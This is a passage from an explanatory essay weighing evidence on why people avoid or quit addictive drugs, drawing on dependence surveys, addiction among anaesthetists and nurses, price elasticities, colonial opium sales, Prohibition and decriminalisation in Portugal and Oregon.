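Selection bias matters more for drugs that fewer people try. About nine in ten Americans in the 1994 study had drunk alcohol, so the figure for alcohol is a fair guide to what happens when almost everyone tries a drug. Only one or two in a hundred had used heroin. Many of them may have been poorer, unhappier or more reckless than other people before they started. If so, other people would become dependent less often if they tried it. In the 2012–13 survey, heroin use was twice as common among people below the poverty line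 as among those well above it, though heroin may have made some users poor.

Surveys of current users find much higher rates of dependence than surveys of everyone who has tried a drug. *Vital Signs*, a report on American heroin use, found that 2.6 people in 1,000 had used heroin in the past year in 2011–13, and 1.9 in 1,000 met the criteria for abuse or dependence. That is nearly three quarters of current users. The comparison leaves out people who tried heroin and lost interest, and so do the impressions of doctors and police officers.

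These estimates also depend on respondents' memory and honesty. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (Cougle, Hakes and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which repeated interviews found twice as much alcohol and cannabis dependence as asking people to look back over their lives. In 2001–02, about 0.35% of Americans over 30 said they had ever used heroin. Eleven years later, 1.46% of those aged 45 and over said they had. Few people start using heroin in middle age, so many respondents in the first survey probably hid their use. This would make estimates of dependence too low if the people who hid their use were mostly dependent, and too high if they were mostly occasional users.

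### Patients who did not seek the drug

Surgical patients take opioids on a surgeon's advice, not out of curiosity or for pleasure. *New Persistent Opioid Use After Minor and Major Surgical Procedures in US Adults* (Brummett et al., 2017) examined the insurance records of 36,177 patients who had not been taking opioids before their operations. About 6% filled an opioid prescription between three and six months afterwards, compared with 0.4% of a group who had no surgery.

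Some of these patients may still have been in pain, so persistent use doesn't necessarily mean they had a disorder. *Postsurgical prescriptions for opioid naive patients and association with overdose and misuse* (Brat et al., 2018) found diagnoses of opioid dependence, abuse or overdose in the records of 0.6% of about a million surgical patients. A little over half of the patients had filled an opioid prescription after surgery, so the rate among those who took the drugs may be nearer 1%. Doctors also fail to record many cases. But even if the true rate were 5%, it would be far below the rate among people who try heroin.

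Selection may explain part of this gap. But patients also usually swallow tablets for only a few days, while they are in pain, and then run out, whereas the American soldiers in Vietnam could keep buying cheap, strong heroin. In Brat's data, each refill was associated with a 44% higher rate of misuse. More exposure may lead to more addiction, or patients already in trouble may ask for more refills. Either way, the low overall rate is only weak evidence for the values reading, because most patients who wanted to continue would have had the usual trouble finding a new supply.

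### How many people stop

Many people who become dependent later recover. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, re-analysed Lopez-Quintero and colleagues' companion study of how long dependence lasted, which used NESARC data. Half of the people who had been dependent on cocaine were in remission within 4 years of becoming dependent, compared with 6 years for cannabis and 16 for alcohol. The yearly recovery rate among those still dependent was roughly constant, at about 16% for cocaine, 11% for cannabis and 4% for alcohol.

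In *Quitting Drugs*, Heyman (2013) defines people as in remission if they were once dependent but have had too few symptoms for a diagnosis during the past year. They may still use the drug, and they may relapse. About 5% of the people who had been dependent on cocaine still met the criteria for dependence well into their forties.

Heroin users often recover as well. In the two surveys that Martins and her co-authors compared, 89% and 83% of people who had ever had a heroin use disorder were in remission. These figures are probably too high, because household surveys miss people who have died or are in prison. An Australian study, *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, followed a group of heroin users for 18 to 20 years, and the share who were dependent fell from 97.6% to 14.5%. The later figure also excludes participants who had died. Of those still in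 the study, 83% had used some other substance in the past month.

Heyman doubts that enough addicts are missing from the American surveys to change the overall pattern. He also reports that people who quit often say they wanted to be better parents or to make their own parents proud, which suggests that they still cared about their families while addicted. But fear of punishment and lack of money are also associated with quitting, so these reports do not show whether people stop because of their values or because of practical pressures.

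The constant rate of recovery is more informative about how addiction works. If every dose made a drug more valuable to the user, as in Redish's original model, people should find it harder to stop the longer they had been addicted. The rate should also fall because those who find it easiest to stop would stop first. Heyman found neither effect, though the dates come from people's memories.

### Does trying a drug rewrite the value function?

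Byrnes argues that taking a drug can change the value function in a way that reading about the drug cannot. For about four in five people who try cocaine, any such change does not lead to dependence.

The first dose is not always pleasant. *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* reports that 65% of 394 people addicted to opioids remembered their first dose as uncomfortable. After they became dependent, 87% of those asked said that the drug gave them pleasure, and the rest said that it had no effect on them. If the value function learned only from how pleasant the drug felt, a bad first experience should have put these people off. Something else must have kept them going, such as friends who used the drug, a hope that it would get better, or "wanting" without liking. (The study left out everyone who disliked the first dose and never took another.)

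Nicotine hardly intoxicates, yet in both NESARC and the 1994 study it made a larger share of its users dependent than any other drug did. Frequent use is probably part of the reason. In the NESARC data that Cougle and his co-authors used, 80% of people who had used nicotine in the past year used it every day, compared with 7% of drinkers. Among people who used a drug at least weekly, the gap between nicotine and cocaine narrowed. In the first interviews, 50.0% of weekly nicotine users and 49.9% of weekly cocaine users had been dependent in the past year, though there were only 58 weekly cocaine users.

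Under the simple update rule, the estimate for a weak reward settles at a low value, so repetition alone would not produce a strong desire. But a smoker with withdrawal symptoms also gets relief from each cigarette, as Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory predicts, so a drug can become hard to give up even if it never gives great pleasure.

Byrnes's claim is therefore plausible if it means that using a drug can make people want it more. But people can become dependent without ceasing to care about other things. A smoker can meet the criteria for dependence through withdrawal, tolerance and failed attempts to quit, and still go to work and love their children as much as before.

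## Do doctors, nurses and pharmacists with easy access become addicted more often?

Health workers seem more likely than other people to misuse the medicines they handle, but their overall rate of addiction is about average. Even among trainee anaesthetists, who regularly give patients strong opioids, official records show a drug or alcohol problem in fewer than one in a hundred.

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists face fewer of the usual obstacles to taking drugs. An anaesthetist who wants fentanyl doesn't need a dealer or money. The label gives the drug's contents and strength, so its effects are more predictable than those of street drugs. If price, supply and uncertainty are the main reasons people refuse drugs, addiction should be much more common among people with such easy access.

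### Anaesthetists in training

*Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2013) used American Board of Anesthesiology records, checked against death records, to study the 44,612 doctors who began anesthesiology training in the United States in those years. It found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 of them. That is 0.86%, or 2.16 cases per 1,000 trainees a year over an average of four years each.

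The researchers knew which drugs 242 of the 384 had used. Of these, 57% had used intravenous opioids (mostly fentanyl), 35% alcohol, 21% marijuana or cocaine, and 19% anaesthetics or sedatives. Some had used more than one. That makes 137 confirmed users of intravenous opioids, or about 3 in every 1,000 trainees. If everyone whose drug was unknown had used them too, the figure would be about 6 in 1,000.

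These rates are for everyone who had access to the drugs, whereas the dependence rates in the previous section were only for people who had tried them. If a quarter of the trainees who tried injecting opioids developed a disorder, roughly as with heroin, the 137 cases would mean that about 550 had tried it, or 1.2% of all trainees. This is a rough guess, because fentanyl may be more addictive than heroin and the records miss some cases, but it suggests that most anaesthetists never try injecting opioids and that few do so without developing a disorder.

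Access also doesn't explain some large differences between trainees. Men developed disorders at four times the rate of women, although they presumably worked in the same operating theatres. The rate was highest after 2003, at 2.87 per 1,000 a year, though anaesthetists had already used fentanyl for decades. *The opioid epidemic and the current prevalence of substance use disorder* (2018) suggests that the rise may reflect the growth of opioid addiction nationwide.

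Qualified anaesthetists have a lower recorded rate than trainees. Of 44,736 who finished their training between 1977 and 2013 without a known substance use problem, 601 later developed one. That is 0.75 cases per 1,000 doctors a year, or an estimated 1.6% over a 30-year career. The rate may be lower because the most vulnerable doctors had already developed problems as trainees, or because problems are easier to hide without supervision.

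### Why the records miss cases

All these figures are minimums. Programme directors knew about 110 of the affected trainees but had not reported the problem to the board on the usual form. Twenty-eight trainees died because of their drug use, but the board had recorded a possible drug problem for only two of them. A trainee who used fentanyl for six months, stopped and told nobody would not appear in the data. Among qualified doctors, a case was usually discovered only through action against a medical licence or a death.

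Anonymous surveys give much higher figures. In one national survey, 15% of American doctors screened positive for alcohol abuse or dependence, and 1.3% reported abusing opioids. Surveys are meant to count everyone with a problem, even a mild one, while the board's records count new cases serious enough to come to official attention. Comparing the trainees' 0.86% with a survey of the general population would therefore make it look as if working with opioids protected people from addiction.

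Still, the broad result would change only if the board had missed a great many cases. If it had missed nine in every ten, the true figure for trainees would be 8.6%, including people whose only problem was alcohol.

The records probably miss more drinkers than opioid users, because a doctor who drinks heavily at home can go unnoticed for years, while one who injects fentanyl may be found unconscious at work. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Substance use disorder in the anaesthetist* describes alcohol as the most common problem in the profession, whereas the American records show intravenous opioids as the most common.

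### How do health workers compare with other people?

*Fatal Drug Overdose Risks of Health Care Workers in the United States* (2023) tracked overdose deaths in the same way among about 176,000 health workers and 1.66 million other workers from 2008 to 2019. *Alcohol-Related Deaths of US Health Care Workers* (Olfson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2024) examined deaths from alcohol in the same population. The table shows hazard ratios, where 2 means that a group died at twice the rate of workers outside health care who were similar in age, sex, income, education and some other respects.

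| Group | Drug overdose | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural health workers | 2.55 | 1.17 |
| Registered nurses | 2.22 | 1.14 |
| Support workers | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| Technicians | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Other clinicians, such as dentists | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Physicians | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Only the first three overdose ratios clearly differ from 1. The physicians' ratio is based on so few deaths that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.19 to 1.93.

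Nurses died of overdoses at more than twice the usual rate, but their alcohol deaths were about average. Olfson and colleagues take this as a sign that health workers are not generally prone to addiction, and that something specific to the job, such as access to medicines, raises their risk. But social and behavioural health workers show the same pattern, and most of them do not handle medicines. Their high rate of overdose deaths must have some other cause, perhaps stress, or past addiction that led some of them to choose the work. That cause could also explain part of the nurses' rate.

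Many workers without special access to drugs are at high risk too. The US CDC's *QuickStats* (2022) reports that the overdose death rate in 2020 was 42.1 per 100,000 among all workers, 162.6 in construction and mining, and 117.9 in food preparation and serving.

Another approach is to compare doctors in different specialties. Between 1979 and 1995, American anaesthetists were nearly three times as likely as internists, who treat adults without surgery, to die of drug-related causes. Both groups had similar education and income, so access is a more plausible explanation here.

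The difference is clearest in which drugs doctors use. *Anesthesiologists with substance use disorders* (2009) compared 102 anaesthetists with other doctors in treatment programmes. The anaesthetists had 2.8 times the odds of being there because of opioids and 0.4 times the odds for alcohol. Injecting was also more common among them, at 41% compared with 10% of the other doctors.

According to *Substance Misuse Among Medical Students, Resident Physicians, and Fellow Physicians*, research in the 1990s found that trainee doctors used less marijuana and cocaine than the general population, but drank at least as much alcohol and took at least as many benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium).

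*Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder* puts the total rate of addiction among doctors and other health workers at about 10%, the same as in the general population, while the 2018 review of anaesthetists describes the rate among doctors as slightly higher. Access may therefore affect which drug doctors become addicted to more than whether they become addicted.

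### Nurses with more and less access

Nurses are useful to study because some can get drugs much more easily than others. Trinkoff, Storr and Wall (1999), in *Prescription-Type Drug Misuse and Workplace Access Among Nurses*, asked nurses how available drugs were at work, how strictly their employer controlled them, and how often the nurses gave them to patients. Nurses with very easy access had about four times the odds of having misused such drugs, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.7 to 10.3 times.

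*The Prevalence of Substance Use and Substance Use Problems in Registered Nurses* (Trinkoff, Selby and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,170 replies to the later Nurse Worklife and Wellness Study, which surveyed nurses in nine American states in 2020–21. In the year before the survey, 9.9% of the nurses had misused prescription-type drugs, compared with 5.9% of the general population, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prescription drug misuse up among nurses during pandemic, study says*. Rates were highest in home and hospice care (19%) and nursing homes (15.8%).

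Yet nurses were no more likely than other people to have a substance use disorder. *Nurse Substance Use* (Trinkoff and Baek, 2024) reports that 6.6% of nurses screened positive for one, compared with 7.4% of the US population. The measures differ, and only 31% of the nurses contacted replied, so the small gap means little. The survey also included only licensed nurses, so it may have missed some who had lost their licence because of a serious problem.

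In a symposium presentation, *Nurse Substance Use*, Trinkoff (2024) said that nurses with high exposure to drugs at work were about three times as likely to report misuse. Hospitals often keep drugs in machines that record every withdrawal, but there are no such controls in a patient's bedroom. But Trinkoff could not tell whether lax workplaces led nurses to misuse drugs or attracted nurses who already did. A better test would follow the same nurses before and after their employer tightened its controls.

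*Nurses have a four-fold risk for overdose of sedatives, hypnotics, and antipsychotics* compared 110,379 Taiwanese nurses with the general population and with other health workers. After adjustment for mental illness, the nurses' risk of overdose was not significantly different from the general population's, but it was nearly four times that of the other health workers. Adjusting for mental illness may hide some of the harm if nursing itself makes people depressed or anxious.

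### Stress, knowledge and self-treatment

People with access to drugs at work also tend to have stressful jobs and to know a lot about medicines. The stress or the knowledge could affect how often they take drugs.

Knowing how addiction develops could discourage a pharmacist from misusing drugs, but a pharmacist may also feel confident of choosing a safe dose. In the 1999 survey, nurses who knew more about controlled drugs were more likely to have misused them, but this difference in knowledge did not explain the link between access and misuse. Nor does the finding show that learning about a drug makes people want it, since people who use a drug have a reason to learn about it.

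Much of what surveys count as misuse is probably self-treatment. *Workplace access, burnout, and prescription drug misuse among Korean hospital nurses* reports that 44% of 1,142 nurses had taken painkillers without a prescription or beyond what a doctor had prescribed. It also reports that 27% had given themselves drips of fluids such as salt water or glucose, and 13.5% had taken antibiotics. People don't take antibiotics for pleasure, so convenience and long shifts are likelier explanations, and they may account for some of the painkiller use as well.

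Self-prescribing is common among doctors too. In *AWARE*, published in 2026, 67.5% of South African trainee anaesthetists prescribed medicines for themselves, and 45% had symptoms of depression. A trainee who takes a sedative to sleep after a night shift wants relief rather than reward for its own sake.

Relief also seems to have been a motive in many fatal cases. *Fatal drug overdoses in healthcare workers* (Algahtani, Gee and colleagues, 2025) examined coroners' reports on 58 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, most of whom were working in health care when they died. At least 37 had taken drugs from work, and illegal drugs contributed to only three deaths. Among the 42 people whose medical history was available, 29 had a diagnosed mental illness and six were treating their own chronic pain. Coroners recorded 28 deaths as suicides. Easy access made these deaths more likely, but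 the deaths are not evidence of how strongly a pleasurable drug tempts people.

Mental illness also often accompanies less extreme cases. In *Workplace interventions for Finnish nurses*, nearly half of 171 nurses disciplined over substance use had both a mental disorder and a substance use disorder. Their mental illness may have led to their drug use or resulted from it.

There is less evidence about pharmacists, although they may have the easiest access of all. *The latest research on abuse by nurses* quotes a specialist who said that nurses misuse prescription drugs more than the general public but no more than doctors or pharmacists. Seven of the 58 people in the British reports were pharmacists and 16 were nurses. Britain has many more nurses than pharmacists, so the risk per person may be higher for pharmacists. But coroners report deaths voluntarily and do not always mention the person's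 job, so the comparison is very uncertain.

### Do drug users choose jobs with access?

Some people might become anaesthetists because they already want the drugs. Warner's data provide limited support for this. Only 15% of the affected trainees had a documented history of a substance use disorder before training, mostly involving alcohol or marijuana. Among those whose date of first drug use was known, half started more than 29 months after training began. Someone who chose the job to get opioids would probably not have waited so long, though trainees had good reason to hide earlier use.

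Specialties also attract different people. In *Substance use among nurses* (1998), Trinkoff and Storr surveyed 4,438 American nurses. Emergency nurses had 3.5 times the odds of using marijuana or cocaine compared with nurses in women's health, paediatrics and general practice, though nurses don't normally get those drugs from work. Use of prescription-type drugs, which nurses can get at work, did not differ between specialties. Differences between specialties may therefore reflect temperament or stress more than access.

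### Access is cheap, but use is not

Health workers who get a drug free may still face serious consequences for taking it. About 7% of Warner's affected trainees died during training. Of the 310 whose problem was discovered during training and who survived training, 56% eventually finished it and 44% became certified specialists. Among those whose drug use became known, it was typically detected about four months after first use. Trinkoff reports that some employers fire any nurse who takes drugs from work.

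The low rates of addiction are therefore compatible with the costs reading. Ana, in the earlier example, cares only about reward and refuses heroin because its costs of 12 outweigh a reward of 10. If she were an anaesthetist, her costs might fall by 4 because the drug would be free and pure, but rise by 6 because she could lose her licence. Her costs would then total 14, giving her a stronger reason to refuse.

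A trainee who refuses for the sake of patients or family would look the same in the records. But the records count against the simpler explanation that most people avoid opioids because they are expensive or hard to find. Anaesthetists have been able to get fentanyl at work for decades, and very few are known to have become addicted to it.

### Doctors who must stay sober to keep their licence

Physician health programmes show how much outside pressure can help someone who is addicted. American states use them to supervise doctors with drug or alcohol problems for several years. The doctors sign a contract, receive treatment and take random drug tests. If they use again, the programme steps in quickly, and they may lose their licence.

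Most doctors in these programmes do well. *Treating Alcoholism As a Chronic Disease* describes a study of 904 doctors in 16 of the programmes. Of those whose outcome was known, 81% completed their contract. Only 19% of the doctors who completed treatment and went back to work showed any sign of drug or alcohol use over five years. Programmes often define relapse strictly. In Ontario, for example, *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme* counted any use of alcohol as a relapse.

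*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* reports that 631 of 802 doctors (79%) were working with an unrestricted licence five years after signing their contracts. Another 11% had lost their licence, and 4% had died. *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions* cites other studies in which 56–86% of doctors and 60–94% of nurses stayed abstinent. The review suggests that binding contracts and frequent testing may help explain why these programmes work better than other treatments.

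The anaesthetists are the most striking case because many of them went back to a job that involved handling opioids. During monitoring, 11% of them failed a drug test, compared with 23% of the other doctors, even though the anaesthetists took more tests. Most knew from experience how rewarding a drug could be, but they apparently stayed off it while they had a lot to lose and were likely to be caught.

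We cannot credit all of this to the threat of losing a licence, because the programmes also provide good treatment and support, and doctors tend to have more money and education than other patients. Comparing doctors who completed their contracts with those who did not doesn't show what the programmes achieved, because relapse is itself a reason for failing to complete a contract. Among those who completed them, 95% still had a licence and fewer than 1% had died, compared with 21% and 17% among those who did not.

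Some European programmes, including those in Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom, could provide a better comparison because they encourage doctors to seek help voluntarily and offer it free. If similar doctors did as well there, the threat of punishment would seem less important. Even if the threat explains the doctors' success, they may want to keep their licences for the work as well as the salary.

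Among Warner's trainees whose drug was known, an estimated 23% had relapsed within five years and 38% within 15, a risk of about 5% a year at first and 2% a year afterwards. Across all the surviving trainees whose problem had come to light, the estimate reached 43% by 30 years. If supervision alone had kept them sober, we would expect relapses to become more common once it ended, but the recorded rate fell. Some doctors may have stopped wanting the drug, or rebuilt a life they did not want to lose. But relapses are easier to hide once the tests stop, so the true rate may have fallen less than the recorded one.

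## How much do price and law change drug use?

When an illegal drug becomes 10% more expensive, people buy about 9% less of it on average. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) drew that average from 35 studies of how much people consume at different prices. Laws affect drug use too, though the size of the effect is harder to measure. Both effects clearly fit the costs reading. But most of this evidence concerns modest price changes and people who already use drugs or come close to using them, so we can learn much less from it about the large majority who don't.

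### Fewer users or smaller doses

Price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption that follows a 1% change in price. Suppose 100 people each take 10 doses of a drug a week at $20 a dose. The price rises by 10% to $22, and four people give up the drug while the other 96 cut down to 9.5 doses each. Total weekly consumption falls from 1,000 doses to 912, or by 8.8%, so the elasticity is −8.8 ÷ 10 = −0.88.

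That figure combines a 4% fall in the number of users (a participation elasticity of −0.4) with a 5% fall in the amount each remaining user took (an elasticity of −0.5). Only the participation elasticity has much bearing on why people refuse drugs, and even it doesn't separate people who never start from people who quit.

A large participation elasticity can still mean very few new users. *The Demand for Illicit Drugs* combined prices from the US Drug Enforcement Administration with survey answers from 49,802 people, and put heroin's participation elasticity between −0.8 and −0.9. In SAMHSA's 2024 survey, about 2 people in 1,000 had used heroin in the past year. If an elasticity of −0.85 held for large price changes, halving the price would raise that to about 3.6 in 1,000, which is an increase of 80%. More than 996 in 1,000 would still not use it. (The estimate is also rough, because a household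 survey of that size probably includes only a hundred or so recent heroin users.)

### Why a price of zero is different

If we use an elasticity to estimate how much of a drug people would take if it were free, the answer depends almost entirely on what we assume about demand at prices nobody has observed. Take a drug that sells 1,000 doses a week at $20, with an elasticity of −0.9 at that price. If demand follows a straight line, each dollar off the price adds 45 doses, so people would take 1,900 doses a week if the drug were free. If the elasticity stays at −0.9 whatever the price, demand grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

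| Price | Doses, straight line | Doses, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| $22 | 910 | 918 |
| $20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $18 | 1,090 | 1,099 |
| $1 | 1,855 | about 14,800 |
| $0 | 1,900 | no limit |

Between $18 and $22, the two curves are so close that no real study could tell them apart. At $1, one predicts eight times as much drug use as the other. At a price of zero, the second curve predicts an infinite number of doses, which is impossible.

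Animal researchers therefore separately measure how much an animal would take at a price of zero, where "price" is the number of responses it must make for each reward. *Oxytocin and orexin systems bidirectionally regulate the ability of opioid cues* fits a curve with one number for this amount and another for how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. The two measures can rank rewards differently. In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, rats cut back less on heroin than on food as the price rose, but they worked more for food at very low prices, which their behavior at high prices would not have predicted.

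### How drinkers respond to price

Economists know more about how price affects the use of alcohol than of other drugs, because alcohol is legal and governments keep changing the tax on it. *Effects of Beverage Alcohol Price and Tax Levels on Drinking*, by Wagenaar, Salois and Komro, collected 1,003 estimates from 112 studies. *Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities* (Nelson, 2013) used 182 studies and tried to correct for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find large effects to be published more often. Nelson relied most on the most precise estimates, because they are less likely to be large by chance.

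| | Wagenaar and colleagues | Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| Wine | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| Spirits | −0.80 | −0.55 |
| All alcohol | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| Heavy drinking | −0.28 | not estimated |

The correction shrinks the figures for each drink by about a third, but barely changes the one for alcohol as a whole.

The figure for heavy drinking, which rests on only ten studies, suggests that the heaviest drinkers respond least to price. However, Xuan, Babor and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “binge drinking and alcohol prices”*, argue that even heavy drinkers clearly drink less when prices rise. *Alcohol quantity and quality price elasticities* describes a British analysis in which harmful drinkers responded more than moderate ones. Wagenaar and colleagues themselves warn against treating elasticity as a fixed property of a drink, since it varies with income, culture and the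 period studied.

### How heroin users respond to price

Research does not support the idea that addiction forces people to buy the same amount of heroin at any price. In *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?*, Gallet (2014) analysed 462 estimates of price elasticity for illicit drugs and found that users of cocaine and heroin responded more to price than marijuana users did.

Gallet's overall average was −0.33, much closer to zero than the −0.9 of Payne and colleagues. The main reason is that about half of Gallet's studies measured whether people used a drug at all, which usually changes less than how much they take. When Payne and colleagues left those studies out, the averages were −0.94 for heroin, −0.84 for cocaine, −0.79 for marijuana and −1.08 for amphetamines. Results vary widely between individual studies, from −0.22 to −2.11 for heroin.

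Street prices are hard to observe, and a dose may contain more or less of the drug than the buyer thinks. Olmstead and colleagues partly avoided these problems in *The Price Elasticity of Demand for Heroin* (2015) by studying the same regular users in their daily lives and in a laboratory. An earlier account, *Estimating the Price Elasticities of Demand for Illicit Drugs* (2014), describes how 120 people reported their purchases to an automated telephone line every day for two weeks, and again six months later. After each two-week period, they said in a laboratory what they would buy in situations modelled on the ones they had reported. The real purchases and the laboratory choices both gave an elasticity of about −0.8.

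So heroin users do buy less when it costs more, but this may have little to do with weighing heroin against its costs. Imagine someone who spends $200 a week on heroin because that is all the money they have. At $20 a dose they buy 10 doses, and at $22 they buy 9.1. Their elasticity is about −0.9, almost exactly the average in the research, although they are spending every dollar they can on the drug. An empty wallet could also explain why heroin users respond more than marijuana users, for whom the drug is usually a smaller expense. (Gallet's own suggestion is that users of hard drugs know more about prices and substitutes.)

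### When the government sold opium

The best evidence on a legal hard drug comes from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, where the colonial government gradually took over the opium trade from 1894. In *How to control drugs* (1993), van Luijk and van Ours describe a state monopoly that imported opium, prepared it for smoking and sold it in its own shops. The prepared opium had a standard strength of 11 to 13% morphine, and they thought street heroin in the 1990s was often not much stronger.

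The government kept the price of opium high to discourage use, but low enough to keep smugglers from taking over. In many places buyers also needed a licence and could buy only once a day. During the 1930s the price in guilders stayed the same for several years while other prices collapsed, so opium became much more expensive in real terms without any new decision to discourage smokers. This makes the period unusually useful for studying how price affects use, although the Depression also cut people's incomes.

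van Ours (1995), in *The Price Elasticity of Hard Drugs*, put the elasticity of opium consumption at −0.7 in the short term and −1.0 in the long term. The larger long-term response fits Becker and Murphy's theory, though the 1993 paper had tried to fit that theory to the data with poor results. In the same paper, the number of users had an elasticity of −0.47, about half the size of the effect on total consumption. Higher prices therefore reduced the number of opium smokers as well as the amount each one smoked.

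Legal opium sales on Java and Madura fell from an average of 29,200 kilograms a year in 1905–09 to 6,700 in 1935–38. Smuggling does not seem to have replaced the lost sales, since the authorities seized about 300 kilograms a year in both periods, but seizures are only a rough measure of smuggling. When the government made licences easier to get in 1927, the number of users rose by around a fifth.

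Price and law leave much unexplained, however. People of Chinese origin made up 47% of opium users but only 1.2% of the population. They earned about five times as much as the indigenous population and faced looser rules, but income can't fully explain the difference, because very few of the colony's 260,000 Dutch residents used opium. The two main groups of users responded to price changes in much the same way, even though one group was far more likely to smoke opium.

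We also can't measure the law's effect simply by comparing strict regions with lenient ones. In *Drug Use and Drug Policy*, van Luijk and van Ours found that the government imposed strict rules where few indigenous people used opium anyway. In the Islamic regions of West Java, for example, opium smoking had never been widespread. A religious community may abstain for its own reasons and get a strict law as a result, which will make the law look like the cause of the abstinence.

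### What Prohibition did to drinking

The United States banned making, transporting and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but not drinking it. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred it from its effects on deaths, mental illness and crime. By their estimate, drinking fell at first to about 30% of its level before the ban, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. It was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

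Some of the early collapse may have come before the ban, so the law's effect may have been weaker than it looks. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) looked at deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997, but deaths had been falling since 1908 and were already close to their lowest level by 1919. After allowing for other influences, Dills and Miron credited national Prohibition with a reduction of only 10–20%. Earlier writers had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and concluded that Prohibition cut cirrhosis by almost half.

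Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking because the disease can take years to develop, which might explain why deaths did not jump when alcohol became legal again. Wartime restrictions and the many state bans may also have contributed to the fall in deaths before 1920, although Dills and Miron thought the state bans had little effect. But Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that the bans significantly reduced alcohol-related deaths once they accounted for when each state actually began enforcing its law and which counties were already dry.

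Evidence from the end of Prohibition is similar. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by Jacks and Pendakur, reports that infant deaths rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7% in neighboring dry counties, whose residents could easily cross the border to drink.

At the other extreme, Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. One possible reason is that people who wanted a drink would pay almost anything for it. Another is that banning alcohol made it more attractive. A third, which has some support in the data, is that prices may not have risen much, because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. In that case, Prohibition was a weak test of whether high prices stop people drinking.

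By the late 1920s, people were still drinking more than half as much as before Prohibition, even according to the larger estimates of its effect. The national ban did not quickly change whatever values or habits kept people drinking.

### Legal cannabis

When a drug is legalised, buyers usually stop fearing arrest, shops replace dealers, and prices tend to fall. A review that Payne and colleagues summarise found that both price and legal risk affect cannabis use. For every 10% fall in price, the number of new users under 18 rises by 3–5% and the number of regular users by 2.5%.

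The number of Americans who used cannabis daily or nearly every day rose from 0.9 million in 1992 to 17.7 million in 2022, according to Jonathan Caulkins (2024) in *Changes in self-reported cannabis use in the United States from 1979 to 2022*. In 2022, they outnumbered daily and near-daily drinkers for the first time. But much of the growth came before any state allowed shops to sell recreational cannabis, and people may also have become more willing to admit using it.

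Comparing states gives a smaller effect. *Association Between Recreational Marijuana Legalization in the United States and Changes in Marijuana Use and Cannabis Use Disorder* (Magdalena Cerdá and colleagues, 2020) is based on surveys from 2008 to 2016. Relative to trends in other states, the share of adults aged 26 and over who used cannabis on at least 20 days a month rose from 2.13% to 2.62% after their state legalised recreational use. Few shops had opened during those early years and prices were still high, so the long-run effect could be larger.

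The rise in daily cannabis use fits the view that price and law keep people from using drugs. It doesn't count for much against the view that people refuse drugs because of their values, since many adults probably think that cannabis, like good food, doesn't threaten their family or work. Legalisation may have changed norms as well as prices and legal risks.

### Portugal and Oregon

American Prohibition changed the law for sellers, whereas decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for users and leaves sales illegal. In 2001 Portugal made possession of a small supply of any drug an administrative offence. Police send users to a panel that can fine them or refer them to treatment, which the government also expanded.

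In *What Can We Learn from the Portuguese Decriminalization of Illicit Drugs?* (2010), Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens found that slightly more adults reported using drugs after decriminalization, while problematic use fell. Reported use rose similarly in Spain and Italy, which had not made the same change in the law. These results don't suggest that many people in Portugal had been avoiding heroin only because they feared a criminal record. Because Portugal also expanded treatment, they can't show what removing penalties alone would have done.

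In February 2021, Oregon replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of hard drugs with a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a helpline for a health screening. Overdose deaths climbed, and the state made possession a crime again in September 2024. Noah Spencer (2023), in *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?*, attributed 182 extra deaths in 2021 to the change. But fentanyl was spreading through Oregon's drug supply at the same time. When Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, they found no link between the law and the deaths. Overdose deaths are also a poor measure of how many people use drugs, since a more dangerous supply can kill more people even if the number of users doesn't rise.

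Neither place had shops that sold heroin of known strength. We can learn something from the two cases about the fear of punishment, but not what people would do with a drug that was cheap, legal and safe.

### People who would refuse at any price

Another approach is to ask people whether they would use hard drugs if the drugs were legal, but their answers may be unreliable. In the Zogby poll, 99% of Americans said they would be unlikely to, which taken literally would mean that the law hardly matters. Yet around 2% of Americans use cocaine in a typical year while it is illegal, so some respondents may have been denying that they would do something they already did. Small shares are also hard to measure. If 10 people in a poll of 1,000 say yes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, or between about one million and nearly five million American adults.

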